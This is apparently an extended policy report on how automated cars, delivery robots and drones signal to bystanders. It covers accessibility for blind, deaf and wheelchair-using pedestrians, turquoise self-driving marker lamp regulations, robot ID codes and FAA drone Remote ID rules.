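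The paper states that participants were not told what the light meant, to test how intuitive it was. But the introductory text in its appendix told them that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The results therefore show how people use a light they already understand, which is an easier case than a stranger's first encounter. Even with this introduction, one participant thought the light would need an explanation.

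### Hearing a quiet machine

A blind pedestrian needs to know that a robot is there before she can use any information about its next move. In July 2026 the National Federation of the Blind (2026), a US membership organisation, complained in a resolution that delivery robots often run quietly and frequently lack audible identification. It asked companies for audible and haptic (touch-based) feedback and accessible apps, and asked policymakers to require nonvisual access.

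One blind person interviewed for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) had heard of guide dogs and robots getting stuck because neither would move over. The interviewees worried even more about drones, which a white cane can't detect. All of them wanted robots to make a distinctive sound.

Car regulators have already dealt with a similar problem in silent hybrid and electric cars. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *2017 Resolutions* (2017), the organisation had been raising concerns about these cars since 2003, and in 2009 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found them twice as likely as petrol cars to be involved in a collision with a pedestrian. Congress passed a law in 2010, and the resulting rule, in the Federal Register (2016), set minimum sound levels for hybrid and electric vehicles. NHTSA's test procedure covers vehicles up to a gross weight of 4,536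 kilograms (10,000 pounds). In 2024 the federation was still campaigning about silent electric vehicles above that weight.

A parallel United Nations rule, Regulation 138, requires quiet cars to make an artificial sound from 0 to 20 kilometres per hour, according to an announcement on the Italian site Zeus News, because above that speed people can hear the tyres and the wind. In the United States the range extends to 30 kilometres per hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Interests other than safety are also involved. Before a 2024 vote on new wording for the UN rule, the European Commission's expert warned that the wording would further disconnect the sounds from safety.

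Neither rule covers knee-high robots on pavements, although the reasoning behind the rules applies well to them. On its *Sidewalk delivery robots* page, the City of Boston asks that robots go not much faster than 5 miles (8 kilometres) an hour, so they always travel at speeds at which regulators consider electric cars too quiet. Some companies, such as Coco, add operating sounds, but there is no common sound for blind people to learn.

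A robot's sound should not resemble a car's. A mobility specialist quoted by the National Center for Mobility Management explains that blind pedestrians traditionally learn to cross when they hear parallel traffic start to move. A robot that sounded like a car pulling away could prompt them to cross at the wrong moment.

Blind people's organisations have also disagreed about added sounds. The American Council of the Blind wanted audible signals at every crossing, while the National Federation of the Blind opposed them, arguing that they were unhelpful and made blind people look incapable of travelling alone. A robot's sound serves a different purpose, because it helps pedestrians locate a hazard and leaves them to decide what to do.

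Xu and colleagues report that speech did best in earlier workshops with blind and low-vision people. But a spoken phrase lasts about a second, and a pedestrian needs to follow a moving robot for longer. A robot therefore needs a steady sound to show where it is and speech to announce what it is about to do.

### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

Speech works much less well for people with hearing loss. After their focus groups, Xu and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment in which 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing, crossed a road on a walking simulator. One car in ten was automated, and it always stopped. It had either no visual signal, a light strip, a strip with the words "SLOWING" and "STOPPED", or a strip with a standing and then a walking figure. The researchers tested each version with and without a voice announcing that the car was slowing and then that it had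 stopped.

All 16 hearing participants heard the voice, but only 9 of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants did. None of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words by ear, and two heard nothing, even though one wore hearing aids. One of these two heard the message when the researchers later replayed it through a headset. Xu and colleagues suspect that this participant had missed it while concentrating on the crossing, which could happen to a hearing person too.

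The voice made people feel safer and trust the car more, but it didn't change how soon they stepped into the road. Visual signals shortened that time from 7.1 seconds to 6.4 with the strip alone and about 6.0 with words or a figure added. Stepping out sooner is a gain only because the car always stopped.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing group looked at the car longer than the hearing group did (4.95 seconds versus 3.32). Xu and colleagues attribute this to caution, but the deaf and hard-of-hearing group was also about 20 years older on average, so age could explain some of the difference. They also report that the light strip alone made hearing people feel safer but not deaf people, although the average gain was 1.03 points in both groups. Only the hearing group's gain was statistically significant, which is weak evidence that the groups differ.

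Words and figures each had drawbacks. Some participants said that English is not the preferred language of some sign language users, and that text is hard to read from a distance. The figures need no English, but 14 people found them unclear, and seven read them like traffic signs, taking the walking man as advice to cross. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with a light and text together. They also advise using the same plain words in speech and on the display, because two sign language users who heard only a noise could match it to the displayed word.

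### Wheelchair users, children and emergency crews

Nine of the people with mobility disabilities interviewed for *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or coming close. Two wanted the robot to signal that it had detected a wheelchair or that they were moving more slowly than others. Some doubted that text would work on such a low machine, which is a reason not to apply the recommendation for cars to delivery robots.

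Other conflicts are about space, and a signal can't settle them. *The robots occupying our sidewalks* (Girma, 2020) recounts how Emily Ackerman was crossing a four-lane street in a power wheelchair when a Starship robot blocked the dropped kerb she needed. She forced her chair up the kerb beside it to get out of the road. An announcement would only have told her that the robot was in her way, which she could already see.

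Girma, who is deafblind, stopped in front of a Starship robot in California to find out how it would react. It halted about a foot from her guide dog and stayed there until she walked around it. She could not have perceived a light or a spoken message. The robot avoided a collision but left her to find a way past it, which a person in a wheelchair on a narrow pavement might not have been able to do.

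Evidence about children is thinner. Boston held workshops at three libraries, where dozens of children moved around delivery robots and suggested how the robots should communicate, and the city used their ideas in its application form for operators. The workshops showed what children would like, but did not test whether they would understand a signal in the street. Colley and colleagues chose a light partly because children can't always read, but tested it only on adults with driving licences. Cities have relied on restrictions instead. Boston asks for extra caution near schools and homes for older people, and Auburn bans robots from school zones while children are present.

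Firefighters and paramedics need a machine to stay out of the way or stay still, and they may have to deal with it over the noise of sirens. Auburn's code frees emergency responders from liability if they have to disable or block a robot for safety. Boston wants companies to be able to lock down and remove their robots. Neither rule ensures that a firefighter who has never seen the robot can find out how to stop it.

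### Noise, clutter and phones

A sound that a few people need adds noise for everyone nearby. Xu and colleagues cite a European Environment Agency finding that harmful levels of transport noise affect more than 20% of Europeans, and three of their participants worried about many vehicles talking at once.

A rough calculation shows how loud a robot has to be. If a blind pedestrian walks at 1.3 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.5, they approach each other at 2.8 metres per second, so she must hear it from about 8 metres away to have three seconds' notice. In the open, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If 50 decibels is enough to stand out at 8 metres, the robot will produce 62 decibels at 2 metres, about as loud as conversation, and 38 at 32 metres, which ordinary street noise would usually cover. The volume should rise and fall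 with the background noise, since a level that suits a main road would be a nuisance in a side street at night.

A signal sent to a phone or wearable would alert one person without disturbing everyone else. One of Xu's deaf participants suggested a vibrating bracelet or smartwatch. Coco is working with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, according to BriefGlance's *Delivery Robots Become Digital Eyes for the Visually Impaired* (2026). But not all blind people use smartphones, as the National Federation of the Blind noted in another resolution at its 2026 convention, and a visitor may not have the right app.

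### Channels for the turning robot

A delivery robot that signals only with a lamp doesn't reach blind people, and one that signals only by voice would miss many deaf people. Using both still doesn't reach someone who is deafblind, and a small child may notice the signals without understanding them. The robot therefore needs to use light and sound, and also to give way to people as it moves.

| Bystander | What reaches them | What else the robot has to do |
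|---|---|---|
| Blind or low vision | A steady sound while it moves, ticking before a turn, then speech | Stop short of a cane or guide dog and move aside |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | Lamps on the left side and the flagpole, and an early veer | Give way even if they don't look |
| Deafblind | Nothing from a distance | Stop, then back away |
| Wheelchair user | Lamps and sound | Keep off dropped kerbs and leave room to pass |
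| Young child | Slowing and stopping | Keep its distance and never count on being understood |
| Emergency crew | Lamps, if sirens drown the sound | Stay stopped, with an obvious stop button |

The ticking would run in time with the indicator for the same two seconds, so a blind pedestrian gets the warning as early as a sighted one. People who have been in a car already associate that sound with turning. The robot can still wait to say "Robot turning" until someone is on course to collide with it. A person looking at a phone may notice the sound or, like the distracted walkers in the hallway experiment, adjust to the robot's movement.

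Backing away matters most when the robot and a person are blocking each other. If someone has stood still in front of the robot for about three seconds and the space behind it is clear, it should reverse the way it came and wait at the edge of the pavement. If it can't reverse, it should call a remote operator. The National Federation of the Blind also requested haptic feedback, which suits customers opening the lid better than passers-by, who should never have to touch the robot to learn that it is there.

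## Showing that a vehicle is driving itself

A car with a person behind the wheel looks the same from outside whether the person or the software is driving. The blue-green marker lamp shows only which of the two is driving. In 2026, regulators at the United Nations and in the United States worked on rules for the lamp.

SAE International, a US engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which engineers call driver support, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to be ready to take over. The lamp showing that a car is driving itself is for Level 3 and above. Without it, a bystander who sees two people reading behind the wheel of similar cars may be unable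 to tell which one is breaking the law.

### What police, drivers and pedestrians could do with it

Police have the clearest use for the lamp. According to the California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), a bulletin for officers, the person in a Mercedes-Benz that is driving itself counts as a "fallback-ready user" rather than the driver. Several provisions of the state's vehicle code then don't apply to them. The lamp lets an officer in the next lane know this without pulling the car over to ask.

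Officers who direct traffic by hand also need to know whether waving at the person in the seat will have any effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), Japan's traffic safety laboratory, NTSEL, gave four reasons for the automated driving system (ADS) lamp in a September 2026 proposal: traffic management, enforcement, social acceptance and smooth passage for emergency vehicles.

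If a car is marked as self-driving, other drivers might stop expecting the person inside to respond to a wave or a flash of the headlights. They might also cut in front of it, confident that it will brake.

Pedestrians gain least from the lamp, because it doesn't show whether the car will stop. It does show that the person behind the wheel isn't making that decision, so a nod from that person doesn't mean the car will stop. But pedestrians have little chance to learn this from Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz fitted with these lamps. Mercedes-Benz says the version it introduced in Germany at the end of 2024 drives the car at up to 95 kilometres an hour in the right-hand lane of the motorway, where nobody crosses on foot.

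Even so, at a meeting of the UN's lighting experts in October 2025, the chair and the experts from France, Japan and the car suppliers' association CLEPA supported making the lamp visible from every direction, to pedestrians and all other road users as well as the police (GlobalAutoRegs, *TF AVSR*, 2025).

### From the "Bresbulb" to a test permit

In 2011, while Nevada was developing regulations for automated driving, officials debated whether such cars should carry a special outside signal. Smith recounts that Bruce Breslow, who then ran the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called the signal the "Bresbulb".

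SAE International published a specification for automated driving marker lamps in May 2019 as a recommended practice, J3134. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (December 2025), covers the lamp's use, performance, installation, activation and switching. The practice is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. California required it when it allowed Mercedes-Benz to try the lamps.

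The California Highway Patrol issued the permit only so that Mercedes-Benz could study how other road users interact with the lamps. The company had to own the test cars and keep a licensed employee in the driver's seat. The lamps had to meet the 2019 version of J3134 and stay off whenever Drive Pilot was not engaged, except during stationary tests and demonstrations. They could share a housing with ordinary lights if they didn't impair those lights. The lamps could stay on the cars for the life of the vehicle, but the company had to disable them if the permit lapsed without a renewal or a change in the law.

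Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* dates the tests in California and Nevada to between 2023 and 2025. California's conditions barred customers from driving cars with working lamps, so the public there had little chance to learn what the turquoise light meant. By October 2026 the question had reached the federal regulator.

### The United Nations draft

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, writes technical rules that many countries use to approve new vehicles. Its lighting group, GRE, has a task force on signals for automated vehicles. In October 2023, Germany and the carmakers' association OICA showed GRE a test car whose lamps followed the basic ideas of both J3134 and a Chinese draft standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023). Both documents specified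 blue-green light. A first set of UN specifications came a year later.

The June 2026 specifications, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, set a permitted brightness range for each lamp in candela, the unit for how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction.

| Lamp | By day (candela) | By night (candela) |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 50–300 | 10–125 |
| Rear | 20–120 | 4–42 |

A lamp needs different brightness levels for day and night because one that is bright enough to notice in sunshine can dazzle people at night or make the lights next to it hard to see. The day and night ranges overlap, however, so a front lamp fixed at 100 candela and a rear lamp fixed at 30 would satisfy both. Later drafts nonetheless include automatic switching between day and night, and the experts were still discussing the transition in November.

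Side lamps have their own values, and whether a vehicle must have them depends on its length. Every lamp must be at least 250 millimetres above the ground. The June specifications cover passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and the small four-wheelers that UN rules class as L6 and L7, but not knee-high delivery robots.

The lamp comes on automatically, and the June specifications prohibit manual switching, so the person in the seat can't turn it on to hide that they are using a phone. Under the September draft, the lamp is on when the automated system is performing the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating the vehicle, such as steering, braking and choosing when to change lane.

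If a remote operator takes over an empty robotaxi, the automated system is no longer driving, so the lamp that signals automated driving should go off. Bystanders would then see a car with nobody in it and no lamp lit. Many would probably assume that the lamp had failed, even though it was working correctly.

### What the drafts leave open

The June specifications describe marker lamps as mandatory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, by September the draft covered their installation only "if fitted" and included a tentative line that nothing in the regulation prevents a country from prohibiting them. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the task force's chair proposed a further condition, that the lamps must not come on in a country that doesn't allow them.

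Under such a rule, a car driving itself into a country that bans the lamp would have to turn it off while the software kept driving. People there could not tell whether an unlit car was driven by a human or by software. The clause makes agreement between governments easier, but it weakens the signal in cross-border traffic, where a common standard should help most.

The task force also has to decide which vehicles need the lamp. A trailer hides the rear lamps of the automated lorry pulling it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GTB, an international group of lighting experts, proposed in November 2026 that trailers above 3.5 tonnes carry folding reflective markers on each side and at the rear, with no connection to the electrical system. These would suit goods companies that let software drive between depots and people drive at either end. But somebody would have to fold the markers away whenever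 a person took the wheel, which is a form of the manual switching that the June specifications ruled out.

Carmakers would also like the marker lamp to serve as a daytime running lamp, the white light that makes a car conspicuous in daylight. A running lamp has to give at least 400 candela, and the brightest marker lamp that the task force is considering gives 300, so one of the limits would have to change. Other open questions include roof-mounted lamps, whether the lamp should light on a parked vehicle and whether agricultural vehicles need one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), a report of the task force's March meeting, also lists the question of whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many countries' traffic law.

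Japan's expert urged GRE in October 2025 to have the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, when another UN group expected to finish its regulation on automated driving. The rules were not ready by then. GRE met again in October 2026, and the task force's papers for 26 November still list disputes over viewing angles, brightness and how far the text should take account of the new American proposal.

### The United States and China

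Smith explains that the US federal lighting standard, FMVSS 108, forbids an additional lamp only if it "impairs the effectiveness" of the lighting that the standard requires. A manufacturer that wants to add a turquoise lamp therefore has to judge for itself whether the lamp would impair the required lighting. State law may still prohibit the lamp, as California's would have without the permit.

On 23 October 2026 NHTSA proposed adding the lamp to the standard. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), carmakers could choose to fit four to eight cyan lamps, with one or two at each end and on each side. The lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together. The minimum height would be 15 inches (381 millimetres), so a lamp at 300 millimetres would meet the UN specification but not the proposed American one. Potter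 adds that the lamps must stay visually separate from other lights and that carmakers couldn't add extra cyan lights along the body.

The American lamp is on only while the automated system is driving and no occupant is expected to monitor it. The UN condition is similar, but the two lamps could differ for a few seconds during a handover. The UN lamp would stay on while the software waits for the occupant to take the wheel, because the software is still driving. The American lamp should go off either when the takeover request begins or when the person takes over, depending on when monitoring is "expected".

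NHTSA would not require the lamp, because it has too little information to justify a requirement, and it has not quantified the safety benefit. The comment period closed on 25 November.

Making the lamp optional is a cautious choice, but it means that only a lit lamp tells bystanders whether a car is driving itself. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cars on a road are driving themselves and half of those carry the lamp. An unlit car then has about a 5% chance of being automated (50 out of 950), which hardly matters. If 500 of the 1,000 were driving themselves and half still carried no lamp, a third of the unlit cars would be automated. An optional lamp is therefore tolerable at first, but the case for requiring it becomes stronger as automated cars become common.

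China has a draft standard for the lamps. Smith photographed a Chinese robotaxi with blue lights at the top corners of its rear window. In November 2026 China submitted a survey to the UN task force. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, 83.6% of the 4,865 people surveyed in 26 provinces supported fitting the lamps to automated vehicles, but only 26.1% accepted a higher price for the vehicle. The survey report recommends dedicated lamps, common technical requirements and enforcement against people who install them without permission.

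### Whether people treat a marked car differently

The lamp could make people bolder or more cautious around the car. The game described earlier predicts that a pedestrian who knows a car will yield crosses more boldly. In the Chinese survey, however, 72.3% of pedestrians said they hesitated on seeing an automated vehicle, 78.1% of cyclists agreed they would slow down, and 64% of drivers agreed they would change lanes to keep away.

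If drivers did change lanes in response to the lamp, it would be a hazard, because each extra lane change risks a collision. But the respondents were answering questions about an unfamiliar object, and people tend to agree with statements that make them sound careful. The survey also didn't compare a marked car with an unmarked one. It shows that many people feel wary of automated vehicles, which would be true with or without a lamp.

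*ADS Marker Lamps* reports road tests of the lamps in the United States and Germany with a specially equipped fleet, and concludes that switching them on did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk to other road users. Mercedes-Benz ran these tests itself, on a product it wants regulators to approve. Its customer studies found high interest in the lamps, but the customers are the people inside the car, who benefit if police leave them alone.

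A test like this needs far fewer encounters to detect a large effect than a small one. Suppose that 20% of drivers who come up behind an ordinary car move to another lane. If the lamp raised that to the 64% in the Chinese survey, fewer than 20 encounters with the lamp on and as many with it off would usually be enough to detect the change. If the lamp raised it only to 25%, a researcher would need about 1,100 encounters of each kind. A modest field test can therefore refute the survey's 64% figure but can easily miss a small effect, which would matter if millions of cars carried the lamp.

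The hidden-driver study at Stanford doesn't settle the question either, because it had no unlabelled car for comparison. The same is true of most evidence of this kind, in which the label comes with an empty-looking seat, visible sensors or an unusual body. Japan has reported two lamp experiments to GRE, but they tested how people perceive two layouts, not what people do after noticing the lamp.

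A fair test would use one car with a visible person at the wheel and switch its self-driving lamp on or off at random before each trip. The software should drive every time, so that the car's behaviour stays the same. Cameras could record other drivers' following distances and lane changes, and whether pedestrians step out. The people who code the recordings should not know whether the lamp was lit. In most places the car could already drive itself with the lamp off, since no rule requires one.

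### Turquoise on the wrong cars

All of this assumes that only automated cars show turquoise. In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith saw driver-support cars from more than one manufacturer with turquoise lights beside the headlights, along a front bumper or on the side mirrors, but had so far noticed few privately owned cars with such lamps lit on public roads. Smith warns that once any car can show turquoise without an automated system in control, nobody can rely on the colour.

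Decorative turquoise lights on cars with driver support would quickly make the lamp unreliable, because automated cars are rare and cars with driver support are common. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 cars on a road are driving themselves and all 10 show the lamp. If 30 driver-support cars have turquoise lights as decoration, only one lit car in four is driving itself. Even with 10 decorated cars, only half of the lit cars would be driving themselves. A police officer who learned this would stop paying attention to the lamp, and it would be hard to win that attention back.

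The mistake is also dangerous for the people inside the car. A driver whose car shows turquoise lights may believe that it can drive itself, and other drivers would see nothing wrong with a person asleep at the wheel.

Existing laws cover the problem only partly. Smith notes that China's industry ministry has repeatedly told developers of driver support not to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 prohibits marketing that is likely to cause confusion about automation. It is unclear whether a strip of coloured light on a bumper counts as marketing. The American test is no better suited, since a decorative turquoise strip can make the marker lamp unreliable as a signal while leaving the brake lights visible.

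A ban on unlisted lamps would be more direct. A proposal reported by Driving Vision News (2025) would amend UN Regulation 48, which covers the installation of vehicle lighting, to prohibit any lamp or lighting function that the regulation doesn't list. OICA asked for several exceptions, and a working group is still considering the matter. The ban would apply when a regulator approves a new type of vehicle, so it would not stop an owner from sticking on a turquoise strip bought online. Smith wants regulators to watch imported and retrofitted vehicles as well as new ones, which would require police and vehicle inspectors to enforce the rule on the road.

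Reserving turquoise for self-driving vehicles is easier now than it will be once millions of other cars have decorative turquoise lights. Regulators could do it before they agree on anything else about the lamp. A country that hasn't decided whether to allow marker lamps can still prohibit turquoise lights on cars that don't drive themselves.

### A label or a signal of intent

A steady lamp looks the same whether the car is accelerating or stopping, so it is little help to someone at the kerb. Tran and colleagues found that research on vehicle signals has instead converged on cues that show intent.

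Signals of intent also produce larger effects in trials. A Korean government project that ran from 2021 to 2026 tested messages projected on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the results that Korea's vehicle testing institute, KATRI, gave the UN task force, the messages cut the time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, and everyone who saw a message that the vehicle was yielding decided to cross. That is impressive but also worrying, because a message that persuades everyone will also persuade them when it is wrong, as the false light strip did in virtual reality.

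Regulators still have good reason to start with status. The car can always detect whether its automated system is on. To signal that it will yield, it has to predict its own behaviour, which may change if a child runs out, and it has to have detected everyone who might act on the signal. Status is also the same for everyone who sees the car, so nobody needs to work out whether the lamp is meant for them. And indicators and brake lights already show much of what a car intends to do, but no existing lamp shows who is driving.

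When there isn't room to show both that a car is driving itself and what it is about to do, its intent should take priority because that matters more to someone who might be in its path. The Japanese proposal would let a marker lamp share its position with a direction indicator, provided that the marker turns off on the side where the indicator is flashing. A person on that side could then see that the car is about to turn, but not whether software is driving.

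The drafts could prevent confusion over the lamp's colour. Researchers often use cyan for yielding, as Colley and colleagues did with the band that pulsed when their simulated car gave way, and the Korean project found that people preferred cyan text. A pedestrian used to such signals could take a steady turquoise lamp as an invitation to cross in front of a car that isn't going to stop. The Japanese and American proposals both require a steady light, which rules out pulsing, but a carmaker could still use the same colour in a separate display to show that the car is giving way. Yielding signals should therefore use another colour or none, so that turquoise is reserved for status.

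The lamp is most useful on a car with a steering wheel and somebody behind it, since that is when people guess wrong about who is driving. It is of little use on a robotaxi with no steering wheel or front seats, unless software and remote operators take turns driving.

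## Making a robot or drone traceable to its operator

A marker lamp shows that software is driving a car, but police and accident victims rely on the number plate to find out who is responsible for it. Delivery robots, humanoid robots and drones have no equivalent unless a separate law requires one. Some US states require companies to put contact details on the outside of their delivery robots. China has begun to record each humanoid robot in a central register under a unique code. Most drones in the United States must broadcast an identifier by radio, and the European Union and Britain have similar rules.

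### A name on the robot

The Arizona Legislature's *Equipment*, a section of the state's traffic code, requires every delivery robot to have a marker that clearly states the owner's name and contact information and a unique identification number. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* requires much the same, but with the operator's name instead of the owner's. The D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* requires the robot to clearly and conspicuously display contact information for the permit holder, but does not mention a name or a number for the individual robot.

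These differences matter after a collision. If a restaurant leases its robots, the owner may be a finance company in another state, but the operator knows who was monitoring the robot at the time. New Hampshire's version is therefore closer to what an injured person needs. The robots in a fleet look alike, so without an identifying number the company has to work out from the time and place which one was involved, and the injured person has to trust its answer.

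Finding the operator is of limited use if the operator can't pay. New Hampshire also requires at least $100,000 of liability insurance for damage the robots cause. In the District of Columbia, a robot that loses its connection, and that its operator can't control directly, has to stop off the roadway, and the owner has to remove it promptly. Someone who finds it blocking a path can use the contact details to report it.

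None of the three provisions sets a letter size. British drivers must be able to read a number plate's 79-millimetre characters from 20 metres away. In the same proportion, 20-millimetre letters would be readable from about 5 metres. A robot driving away at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in a little over three seconds, which is long enough to read a company's name but not to memorise a telephone number. Most people would take a photograph instead. A blind pedestrian can't do either, so the company's remote staff should be able to speak to people through the robot.

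Even so, a plate needs no app and can still be read when the robot has broken down or its battery is flat, which is when somebody is most likely to want to find its owner.

### China's codes for humanoid robots

On 22 May 2026 a standards committee backed by China's industry ministry launched a register for humanoid robots, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Each robot gets a 29-character code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) gives the format as two characters for the country, then four for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. More than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies already had codes by early June.

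周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that every humanoid robot sold or used in China must be on file and keep the same identity code for its whole life. A repair firm that replaces a key component needs authorisation, and must relink the code to the robot and retest it.

Accounts differ on whether a passer-by can read the code. Guangming Daily reported on 2 June that people who meet a robot in the street can scan its "ID card" with a phone to see its manufacturer, model and production date. Eight days later, Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) described the cards as expected in the future. The code was in a database by then, but it may not have been visible on many robots.

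A draft rule that China's industry ministry published in early November would require a visible code. According to *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), on the financial news site 中财网, manufacturers would have to apply the code in at least three forms: digital, human-readable and machine-readable. The code would have to be clear, durable and hard to replace, and manufacturers would have to file it within 20 working days of applying it.

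IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) adds that the draft covers all robots, including industrial and service robots, and is open for comment until 5 December. It would presumably apply to delivery robots too. The national coding standard behind the draft is also unfinished. Such standards are voluntary, but this one would in effect become binding if the rule required manufacturers to follow it.

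Even a visible code leads to the manufacturer, because none of its 29 characters identifies the operator. That helps if a faulty joint makes a robot's arm hit someone, but a person injured by a robot with no defect that a shop sent into a crowd needs to find the shop. In March 2026 police in Macau reportedly took away a humanoid robot that had startled passers-by. The officers could not have identified who brought it there from the code alone.

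The register's designers were trying to solve a different problem, how to determine the cause of an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, pointed out that without reliable data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defective product. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the platform records joint wear, battery condition and software training history, which would help an investigator. It also notes that the code does not determine who is responsible for what a robot does.

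A car has a chassis number, which the manufacturer assigns and which never changes, and a number plate, which the authorities link to the car's current keeper. China's code is closer to the chassis number. It could also serve as a number plate if the register recorded each robot's operator and was updated whenever the robot changed hands.

### What a drone has to broadcast

People can read a registration number on a small drone only when the drone is close, so the number is little use when the drone is 60 metres up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, already required owners to mark this number on the outside of the drone when it issued its Remote ID rule in January 2021. Congress had told the agency in 2016 to develop a way of identifying drones and their operators remotely. Manufacturers had to comply with the rule from September 2022 and pilots from September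 2023.

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), usually called Part 89, lets a pilot comply in three ways. The pilot can fly a "standard" drone, which has a built-in transmitter, or attach a broadcast module, typically to an older or home-built drone. Modules send slightly less information than built-in transmitters. The pilot can also fly without a transmitter inside an FAA-recognized identification area.

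| Message element | Standard drone | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The drone's serial number or a session ID | The module's serial number |
| Drone's position, altitude and velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Position and altitude on the ground | Control station | Take-off point |
| Time of the measurement | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

A session ID can replace the serial number to give the operator more privacy. A module's serial number identifies the module instead of the aircraft, so the number stays the same when an owner moves the module between drones.

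A standard drone has to send at least one message per second, using radio frequencies that ordinary phones can receive. It tests its own transmitter and must be unable to take off if the transmitter isn't working. If the broadcast fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. Part 89 requires pilots to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight only if they use a module, although other rules usually require it for standard drones too.

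Only community-based organisations, such as model-aircraft clubs, and educational institutions can apply for a recognised area. Approval lasts four years and is renewable. The drone and its pilot must both stay inside the boundary, and the pilot must keep the drone in sight. Neighbours can't identify individual drones there, but they can tell which organisation to complain to without a radio receiver.

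The other exemptions are harder for a bystander to recognise. The agency can authorise flights without Remote ID for aeronautical research, and manufacturers can build drones without it for the US government. The rule covers drones that owners have to register, which leaves out most recreational drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. Many popular camera drones weigh just under that limit.

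Drones can't comply by using ADS-B, the system crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. The agency was concerned that large numbers of drones would saturate the frequencies and make signals from crewed aircraft harder to receive.

### Why the FAA dropped internet reporting

The FAA's 2019 proposal would also have required most drones to send their messages over the internet to private service companies that would pass the information on. The FAA (2021) received about 53,000 comments and dropped the requirement, citing public opposition and unforeseen technical problems. DRONELIFE, a trade publication, adds that the agency had cybersecurity concerns about networked systems.

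Dropping the internet requirement made the rule much cheaper. The agency estimated the net cost over ten years at $227 million, compared with $582 million for the proposal, partly because owners could now fit modules to drones they already had. Drones could also comply in places with no internet connection.

Broadcasting is better than an internet service for a bystander in the countryside, who may have no mobile coverage. But the information is available only near the drone while it is flying. The agency also had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts, so a householder who learns in the evening that a drone hovered over her garden at noon has no official record of the broadcast to ask about. An internet service could have kept such a record, but it would also have recorded where thousands of law-abiding pilots had been.

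### What the householder learns

A suitable phone app shows the householder the drone's identifier, position, altitude and speed, and the position of the control station. It doesn't show the pilot's name, the purpose of the flight or whether the camera is on.

She also has to be quick if the drone is only passing. Suppose her phone can receive the signal from 400 metres away and the drone flies straight over at 15 metres per second. It is in range for 800 metres, or about 53 seconds. If she notices it only when it is overhead, she has about 27 seconds left, which is too short if she needs half a minute to find her phone and open the app. A drone that passes 300 metres to one side is in range for only about 35 seconds. The 400-metre range is an assumption, since walls and trees shorten it and some phones can't receive every format that drones use.

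A drone that hovers over a resident's garden for five minutes is the one most likely to bother her, and it gives her plenty of time to identify it. But its reported position may not prove much, because it only has to be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true position 95% of the time. If the gardens in her street are 10 metres wide, a drone that appears to be over hers could be three gardens away. The altitude can be out by 150 feet (46 metres), so a drone reported at 60 metres could be low enough to have a view into an upstairs window.

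The control station's position is the most useful item because it may lead her to a person. It has the same 30-metre margin. In a terrace of 6-metre-wide houses, that covers about ten houses on one side of the street. In a park, she would look for somebody holding a controller. If the drone uses a module, she sees only where it took off, and the pilot may have walked away since.

To get a name, she has to go through the authorities. The owner registers the serial number with the FAA, along with a name and contact information. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a case about the rule, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit explained that the Privacy Act protects those details. The FAA may match them to a broadcast, or disclose them to police, only when necessary and relevant to an FAA enforcement activity. The agency enforces flying rules, so a complaint about dangerous flying would fit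 this condition better than one about filming, which she is more likely to have.

She should therefore take a screenshot that shows the identifier, the time and both positions, and photograph the drone. If she goes to find the pilot, a polite question may quickly settle the matter, since a roofer inspecting the house next door, for example, has no reason to hide. But the pilot may also be someone who doesn't want to be found.

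### The pilot's position

The broadcast also puts the pilot at risk, because anyone nearby with the app can see where the pilot is standing. An angry neighbour could use it to confront a teenager flying alone in a field, or a thief could use it to find someone with an expensive drone. A session ID doesn't reduce this risk, because it replaces the drone's serial number but the pilot's position is still broadcast.

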